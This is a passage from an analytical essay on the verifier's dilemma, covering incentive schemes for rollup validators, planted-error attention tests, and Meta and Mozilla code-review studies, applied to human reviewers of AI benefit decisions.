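In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) combined the two problems in a game with one asserter and n validators. The asserter gains G from a false claim if nobody catches it and loses a deposit R if somebody does. Each validator can pay c to check the claim. Those who catch a false claim split the asserter's deposit equally. If nobody catches it, every validator loses its own stake, L.

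The asserter can't always be honest in equilibrium, because the validators would stop checking and it would then do better to cheat. Nor can the validators always check, because the asserter would stop cheating and they would be wasting their effort. So both sides mix. The asserter is indifferent between cheating and honesty when its expected gain equals its expected loss:

P0 × G = (1 − P0) × R

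This gives the probability that nobody checks:

P0 = R/(R + G)

The number of validators does not appear in the formula. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, the rollup holds $1 billion, the asserter's deposit is $1 million, each validator's stake is $100,000 and a check costs $1. P0 is then about 0.1% for any number of validators:

| Validators | Each one checks | Nobody checks (P0) | False claims per ten million | Undetected false claims per billion |
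|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 0.1% | 19 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 74.8% | 0.1% | 37 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 0.1% | 53 | 5.3 |

Each validator checks less often as the group grows, just enough to keep P0 constant. What rises is the rate of cheating, and the rate of undetected false claims rises with it. (The last column multiplies the cheating rate by P0. For twelve validators the paper's text gives a failure rate of about 3.4 per million, because it multiplies by the 99.9% chance that somebody checks instead of the 0.1% chance that nobody does.)

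The cheating rate rises because validators share the reward. A lone validator who catches a false claim gains $1 million and avoids losing $100,000, so a $1 check is worthwhile if at least one claim in 1.1 million is false. With twelve validators, about five check each claim, and a finder's share of the deposit averages about $190,000. Checking also rarely saves a validator's own stake, since another validator would almost certainly have caught the false claim. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least one claim in 190,000 is false, and in equilibrium the asserter cheats exactly that often.

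Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that a rollup should have as few validators as possible, but they see a reason to have more than one because some may be offline. If a lone validator's computer fails, nobody checks, whereas if two of twelve fail, P0 rises only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

The failure rates are tiny in every row. Arbitrum's main rollup posts a claim about once an hour, so twelve validators would see a false claim every 22 years or so and miss one every 22,000 years. But validators probably could not learn such a low cheating rate from experience. If they come to believe that nobody cheats, they have no reason to check under the model. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their model because some validators are altruistic or care about their reputation.

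### Cheating compared with honest errors

In Diekmann's game, the reviewers' own costs and losses determine how often they skip the check. Here, the asserter's gain and deposit determine how often the validators skip it, and the validators' costs and losses determine how often the asserter cheats. Cheaper checks therefore reduce cheating without leading to more checking. A larger deposit makes validators check less, because less checking is enough to deter an asserter with more to lose. If the asserter in the example had to deposit $10 million, P0 would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

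An AI system's accidental errors don't respond in this way, so adding reviewers doesn't change e, and it raises P0. But an agency's files can contain both kinds of error. If claimants learn to word a form so that the AI approves it, the number who try will depend on how often reviewers read the files.

The reward for catching a cheat also protects rollups from much of the harm that free-riding does elsewhere. Suppose the system destroyed the asserter's deposit instead of paying it to the finders. A check would then benefit a validator only if nobody else had made one, as in the volunteer's dilemma. P0 would still be 0.1%, but the validators would be willing to check only if the cheating rate were

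e = c/(L × q^(n−1))

That is one claim in 100,000 with a single validator and one in 178 with twelve. Undetected false claims would rise from 10 to about 5,600 per billion, which is roughly a thousand times the rate when twelve validators share the deposit. Real systems pay out only part of the deposit, because an asserter could otherwise cheat, challenge itself under another name and get its money back.

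### One validator without colleagues

Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, studied the verifier's dilemma with a single validator, who has no one to free-ride on. The validator can search for an error before deciding whether to challenge, or challenge without searching. It earns half the asserter's stake if its challenge is correct and loses its own stake if the challenge is mistaken.

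In Landis's example, the two stakes are equal, a search costs 1/24 of a stake, and successful cheating gains 24 stakes. In the equilibrium for these numbers, the asserter cheats on one claim in 12, and the validator skips one search in 25 and never challenges blindly, so one claim in 300 is false and undetected. Landis instead describes an asserter that cheats about 30% of the time and a validator that skips 20% of searches. This is not an equilibrium, because the validator would do better to search every time if cheating were that common.

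Her main conclusion still holds after the correction. A lone validator facing a possible cheat does not check every claim, whereas a lone reviewer in Diekmann's game reads every file. Assigning the checking to one person would therefore remove the free-riding but not the verifier's dilemma.

### Testing whether validators are paying attention

Mamageishvili and Felten's remedy is an attention test. For each claim, a validator combines the result of the calculation with its own secret key to produce a number that looks random. If the number falls below a threshold, the validator must post a response. A validator that hasn't done the calculation can't tell whether it must respond, and any validator that fails to respond when required loses its stake.

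Let t be the probability of having to respond, F the penalty for failing to do so, p the payment for a correct response and k the cost of posting it. Checking is the better choice when

t > c/(F + p − k)

This condition does not depend on what the other validators do. If F is the $100,000 stake, c is $1 and the payment just covers the cost of posting, the condition holds whenever the test probability is above 1 in 100,000. Every validator then checks every claim, and the asserter has no reason to cheat.

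The penalty keeps validators from skipping checks, but they could still leave the system. To keep them, the system has to pay enough on average to cover the checks and the interest validators could have earned on their stakes. Mamageishvili and Felten find that rare tests with very large payments do this most cheaply, although a system can't offer arbitrarily large sums.

In *Looking for Attention*, Lee (2025) developed a more detailed design called the Randomized Attention Test. An asserter posts each result as a short code computed from two other codes. A program on the blockchain occasionally picks one validator at random, who must submit those two codes within a time limit. A validator who has repeated the calculation already has them.

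Each test is given to one validator, so adding validators lowers each one's chance of being tested. Lee's condition for everyone to check is that the cost of checking a claim is no more than the penalty times the chance of a test, divided by the number of validators. Doubling the number of validators therefore requires twice as many tests or twice the penalty to keep each validator's incentive to check the same.

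In his example, running a validator costs $600 a month, which is about 14 cents for each ten-minute period between claims. With ten validators and a penalty of $498, the system has to test somebody in 0.28% of the periods. This means that each validator faces a test about every 25 days, and the penalty equals what it would have saved by switching off its computer for those 25 days. (The paper prints 75 days, which does not fit its own figure of 0.4 tests a day among ten validators.)

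Passing the test shows that a validator has followed the calculation, but not that it could stop a false claim. Lee mentions Kroma, a rollup where faulty software settings caused trouble with a challenge in 2024. An agency could have a similar problem if its reviewers found errors but did not know how to block a decision.

Conway and colleagues apply the same test to AI. In their system, one party runs an AI model and posts its answer, and validators can rerun the model. They prove that validators always check when the probability of a test times the penalty exceeds the cost of a check. In their example, rerunning the model costs a tenth of a cent and the tests add two-tenths of a cent per request. These validators only confirm that the model gave the posted answer. If the model wrongly recommends refusing a benefit claim, rerunning it will produce the same recommendation.

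### Planting errors in a reviewer's files

For people who judge whether an AI decision is right, the planted errors that Yin and colleagues proposed can serve as attention tests. Suppose a share t of files contain a planted error and missing one costs the reviewer F. Reading a file then saves the reviewer tF on average, whatever colleagues do, so reading is worthwhile when

tF > c

If reading takes one hour and the penalty equals 100 hours' work, the agency has to plant errors in more than 1% of files. Unlike Lee's tests, planted errors don't have to become more frequent as the panel grows, because each one tests everyone who receives the file.

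Tests that are too weak to make everyone read still help, because they reduce the net burden of reading from c to c − tF, which replaces c in the formula for P0. If eL is five hours and the penalty is 50 hours on 1% of files, the net burden falls to half an hour. P0 then falls from 0.04 to 0.01 in a pair and from 0.167 to 0.077 in a group of ten.

Real errors can also serve as tests. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, validators can be fined for staying silent about a false claim that somebody else reports. An agency could similarly penalise every reviewer who approved a file in which a colleague found an error. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reading a file takes an hour, a penalty equivalent to more than 20 hours of a reviewer's time makes reading worthwhile for everyone, provided that each reviewer loses at least as much when the whole panel misses an error. Like pay for accuracy,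 the penalty has to rise as the AI improves, reaching 100 hours at an error rate of 1%.

### Tests that people recognise

Landis considered having some asserters make deliberate mistakes, but worried that validators would learn which asserters these were and check only their claims. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit, which forces a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000 and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. Whoever does the task must commit to a right answer and a wrong one before learning which to submit, and the checkers learn which one was required only after they have decided whether to object.

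Airports have long used planted tests. At many of them, software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 security officers at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons inserted in a bag.

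Officers may notice fewer of these flaws at work. In the study, they knew that every image contained a planted weapon and had just spent an hour learning what the flaws looked like. When asked for a general impression, they rated only 14% of the images as artificial. But if reviewers recognised 34% of planted errors at a glance, only the other 66% would give them a reason to read, and the agency in the earlier example would have to plant errors in 1.5% of files instead of 1%. The test results would also overstate how many real errors the reviewers catch. Officers at this airport caught 88% of the planted weapons, and they may catch fewer real ones if they found some of the planted ones by their flaws.

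### Reviewers who pool their answers

One careful reader could help a whole panel pass the tests by sharing results. In *Proof of Diligence*, Sheng, Rana and colleagues (2024) designed a scheme that pays validators for proving they did a calculation. When they extended their model to let validators share results, the equilibrium tended to favour collusion. They propose paying any validator who secretly reports the others, so that nobody can trust an agreement to collude.

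This does not help when the colluders are all the same person. Anchuri and colleagues point out that one operator can register under many names, do the calculation once and collect a reward for each name. Whether an operator will do so depends on the cost of each extra name. They estimate that on Arbitrum's main rollup, running a computer costs $1.00 an hour and producing the proofs for another name costs $0.91. If the total reward does not shrink as more names register, at most two independent operators can be in an equilibrium where each uses only one name. Making the proofs harder to produce raises the limit to 29.

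An agency knows who its reviewers are, but they can still share their findings with each other. Suppose three reviewers each read a third of the files and share what they find. All three will do equally well on the tests, but the agency will get one reading per file instead of three. If one reading always reveals an error, this does no harm and saves two-thirds of the work. If a reading reveals only 70% of errors, the panel misses 30%, compared with 2.7% when all three read every file.

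### Penalties that staff would accept

Validators put up a stake before they start, so the system can easily take money from them. Few employees would accept losing 100 hours' pay, about two and a half weeks' wages, for one missed error. With a penalty of 10 hours' pay, the agency would have to plant errors in more than 10% of files.

Fines also fall on people who read carefully. If careful readners notice 70% of errors, a fine of 100 hours' pay gives them enough incentive to read only if more than 1.4% of files contain planted errors. At that rate, someone who reads every file will miss 30% of the planted errors and lose about 0.43 hours' pay per file, or nearly three and a half hours' pay a day at eight files a day. A bonus for each planted error caught gives the same incentive without this unfairness, but the agency has to pay for it.

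Airports use a milder penalty and base it on many tests. Under European Union rules, officers whose success rate on planted images falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. This protects careful officers who occasionally miss a weapon, but building up a record takes time, because a few tests aren't enough to tell whether a reviewer was unlucky or skipped files. If 1% of files contain planted errors and a reviewer handles eight files a day, twenty tests take 250 working days. Planting errors in 10% of files would cut that to 25 working days, but reviewers would then spend a tenth of their time on files where the agency already knew the answer.

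## Code reviewers at Meta and Mozilla

Planted errors and fines give people a reason to check even when a colleague might do it. A simpler remedy is to tell one person that checking is their job. Two studies of code review, in which programmers read one another's changes before the software goes into use, seem to have conflicting results on whether this helps.

At Meta and Mozilla, the author of a code change can ask either a named colleague or a whole group to review it. One approval is usually enough, so a group request creates a volunteer's dilemma. But a change that nobody reviews does not go into use, so free-riding causes delay rather than unchecked code.

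### Adding a name at Meta

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on 12,500 code authors at Meta in spring 2023. The researchers suspected that changes sent only to a group were reviewed slowly because each member thought someone else would deal with them. For a randomly chosen half of the code authors, Meta's software also named one person on every group-only request, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest. The other half's requests went to the group alone.

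Naming a reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Time in review is the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer or being read, excluding the time the author spends reworking it. Meta then began naming a reviewer on all requests sent only to a group.

One developer objected that the named reviewers would have less time for other changes. Rigby and colleagues looked at changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant slowdown. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the experiment split the developers who wrote the changes into two groups but did not split the reviewers. If the extra work slowed everyone's changes equally, comparing the two groups would not show it.

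Sharing reviewers could also have exaggerated the main result. If people handled requests that named them before requests to their group, the group requests waited longer than they otherwise would have. Some of the 11.6% would then come from named requests being handled first, an advantage that would disappear if every request named a reviewer.

The software also chose people who were likely to respond. Its ranking gave most weight to how long a candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they had been assigned. In a previous trial, at least one of its top three candidates took part in the review 73% of the time. Naming a random member of the group might therefore help less.

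### How a name removes the wait

Diekmann's game can be adapted to show how group requests cause delay. Suppose a review costs c, and each day of delay costs every member of the group w. In the symmetric equilibrium, each member keeps waiting but may give in and do the review at any moment. Waiting another day costs w, and it is worthwhile only if there is a good enough chance that a colleague will step in and save the waiter c. For people to be indifferent, the other n − 1 members must together step in at a rate of w/c per day. Adding the last member gives

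average wait = (c/w) × (n − 1)/n

If a review takes an hour and each day of delay is as bad for every member as losing fifteen minutes, a pair waits two days on average and a group of ten waits 3.6 days. Each person's expected loss is again c for any group size.

Naming a reviewer moves the group to one of the equilibria in which a known person acts, and that person gains nothing by waiting.

In this model, naming one reviewer removes the wait entirely, but at Meta the time in review fell by only about a ninth. That time also includes reading the change, and the named person may be busy or away. Many groups probably also had habits that settled who would take a change, so there was less delay to remove. Naming someone may also put pressure on them, because a late review with their name on it looks bad to the author. The experiment cannot separate that pressure from the effect of knowing whose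 turn it is.

### Fewer faults after group requests at Mozilla

*Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,318 changes to Firefox. Developers or automatic rules had first sent a third of the changes only to groups, 63% only to individuals, and the rest to both. The researchers measured quality by regressions, which are faults that break something that used to work. Mozilla had traced a regression to about a quarter of the changes.

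The researchers adjusted for the size and type of the change, the author's record, the team and other factors, and found that changes sent to a group for review had 0.70 times the odds of causing a regression compared with those sent to an individual. If a change has a 28% chance of causing a regression after an individual request, it has about a 21% chance after a group request. Groups also approved changes about three and a half hours sooner, a small difference compared with the model's baseline of 3.6 days. The type of request explained almost none of the variation in speed.

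Changes received 1.16 completed reviews on average after either type of request, so extra reviewers do not explain the lower regression rate. Kucera and colleagues excluded abandoned and unfinished changes, where requests that groups ignored would show up. These changes were equally common after both types of request, so the comparison does not seem to omit many ignored group requests.

They also presented the results to nine senior developers, then held a discussion with five and surveyed the other four. The developers said they used group requests when they did not know whom to ask, and to spread the work, since otherwise the same few experts would get most of the reviews and newer colleagues would not learn the code. They also said that asking a group gains little when only one person is qualified to review a change. Their views help explain how Mozilla uses groups, but are weak evidence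 that groups improve quality, because the developers had just heard that finding.

### Which changes went to groups

Mozilla did not assign changes to groups at random. Automatic rules, which can depend on the files a change touches, made 18.6% of the requests and strongly favoured groups. Mozilla's guidance, still current in June 2026, was for authors to ask their mentor if they had one, and otherwise to use a group if one covered the code. Individuals would therefore have received more changes from newcomers and more changes to code that no group looked after. Such code may be easier to break, whoever reviews it.

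Kucera and colleagues tested whether the number of reviewers, the automatic rules, or the code author's expertise or employment at Mozilla could explain the difference in regressions, and found that none did. But their model accounts for little of the variation in which changes cause regressions, so unmeasured differences between the changes could still contribute to the difference.

Another possible problem is that some regressions take months to surface, so recent changes look safer than they are. Kucera and colleagues argue that this affects both types of request equally, but that is true only if the mix of requests stayed the same. If group requests became more common over the period, they would look better than they should.

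### Can both results be right?

The two studies mostly measured different things. Rigby and colleagues did not report how many faults got past review, so their findings do not contradict Mozilla's lower regression rate. The results conflict only on speed, and even there the comparisons differ. The Meta study compared requests to a group with requests to the same kind of group plus a suitable named person, while the Mozilla study compared group requests with requests to an individual, usually one the author had picked.

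Mozilla's *Getting reviews* now advises patch authors to prefer groups over individual reviewers, because an individual may be on holiday. At Meta, the group could still step in if the named person was away. Mozilla also attributes most delays to reviewers forgetting, and encourages them to install a badge that shows how many reviews are waiting for them. The badge helps reviewers remember, but it doesn't determine which member of a group should act.

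*Phabricator Etiquette Part 1*, a guide to code review at Mozilla on ahal.ca, advises reviewers who take a request sent to a group to replace the group's name with their own. This removes the change from everyone else's queue, so two people don't review it by accident, but someone still has to volunteer to take the request.

For some groups, the software chooses that person. Mozilla's *Phabricator Reviewer Rotation* describes how the software replaces the group with its next available member. Meta's remedy also assigns one member, but picks at random instead of by turn. Mozilla's rotated requests probably had little influence on the comparison by Kucera and colleagues, because they look like deleted group requests, which the main model excluded.

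Sending a review request to a group may also attract better reviewers. People who know the code can review it with less effort, so they are more likely to volunteer. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), familiarity with the code is also one of the strongest predictors of how many defects a reviewer finds. Code authors who choose their own reviewers may try to avoid a rigorous review by repeatedly asking the same people.

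Kucera and colleagues think this difference in who reviews the code is the most plausible explanation, but they did not test it. If reviewers picked by authors catch 60% of the errors that would cause regressions, self-selected reviewers would have to catch only about 69% to account for the fall from 28% to 21%.

An organisation that names reviewers could lose this advantage. Meta judged its ranking by whether the recommended people went on to review the change, not by how many errors they found.

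### Approval without reading

Neither study shows whether the person who approved a change had read it. Rigby and colleagues came closest by measuring how long reviewers spent on the page that displays the change, though a reviewer can have the page open without reading it. Naming a reviewer made no significant difference to that time, so there is no sign that the named people rushed.

Regressions are an even less direct measure, because a careful author's change may work even if the reviewer approved it without reading it. Reviewers may also give a required approval without reading the change. In Mozilla's *reviewers group for addons*, a request to create a group that would have to approve changes to certain files, a developer noted that the "review" would often consist of deciding that the group did not need to be involved.

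The records are no clearer for code written by AI. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written changes in popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% of the changes, and visible human participation in only 16%. Someone may have read some of the 61% carefully and approved them without comment, but the researchers could not tell these from changes that nobody had looked at.

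Named reviewers may read more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify what an automated system told them. But accountability for speed has the opposite effect, because a reviewer whose manager sees only how long each file waits can shorten the wait by signing without reading.

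The named person also has the same incentives as someone working alone, who stops reading once the AI is accurate enough. The agency would still need attention tests to check whether that person reads the files.

### Naming a reviewer for an AI decision

An agency can easily coordinate its readers the same way by naming a reader for each file, skipping people who are away, and letting the rest of the group see whose turn it is. Meta's result suggests that this would shorten the wait even for groups that already get their work done.

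People who submit changes to Firefox want them approved, and Mozilla tells them to contact the reviewer or group after two or three business days of silence. An AI system's recommendation may have nobody to follow up on it in this way. If the agency holds every recommendation until someone signs it, a forgotten file causes a delay that the claimant may notice. If recommendations take effect unless someone objects, the file goes through unread and nobody learns that the named person forgot it.

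Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that reviewers' willingness to spend time on an AI-written change depended partly on whether an identifiable person would take responsibility for it afterwards. The person who submitted the code can take that responsibility, but for a benefit decision the reviewer may be the only person who could.

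The named person also needs time to read. Meta ran its experiment before AI agents greatly increased the amount of code. Adams, Banga and colleagues report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta now lets software approve many low-risk changes and sends riskier ones to people. In the game, this gives reviewers more reason to read, because the changes that reach them are more likely to be wrong.

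Naming one person as the only reviewer would ensure that somebody looked at the code, but even a careful reviewer could miss an error. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a piece of code with a planted security flaw. Even after a warning that the code contained a flaw, 60 of them (41%) failed to find it.

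In the earlier example where a check costs 5 and readers notice 70% of errors, one named reader misses 30% of wrong decisions, while ten people who free-ride on one another miss 5.3%. Replacing the group with one person would end the free-riding but let far more errors through.

Naming three of the ten would work better than either, since three people who all read every file miss only 2.7% of errors if their misses are independent. A third reading prevents an average loss of 6.3, which outweighs the effort of reading, but a fourth would prevent only 1.9, which doesn't, so the other seven don't need to read the file. This works only if each of the three bears the full loss from an error instead of a share of the blame.

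Some decisions are also too complicated for one person to answer for. Bodkin and colleagues think this is true of AI research, where one piece of work may involve hundreds of AI agents. They propose that outside auditors question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without an AI's help. Every important aspect would need at least one person who understands it, but nobody would have to understand the whole. An agency could similarly name one reviewer for the medical evidence in a claim and another for the legal rules, although each part would then depend on one person's ability to spot an error.

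The same kind of questioning could reveal reviewers who approve files without reading them. If a reviewer cannot explain a quarter of the decisions they signed, a random sample of 17 has a 99% chance of including at least one they cannot explain.
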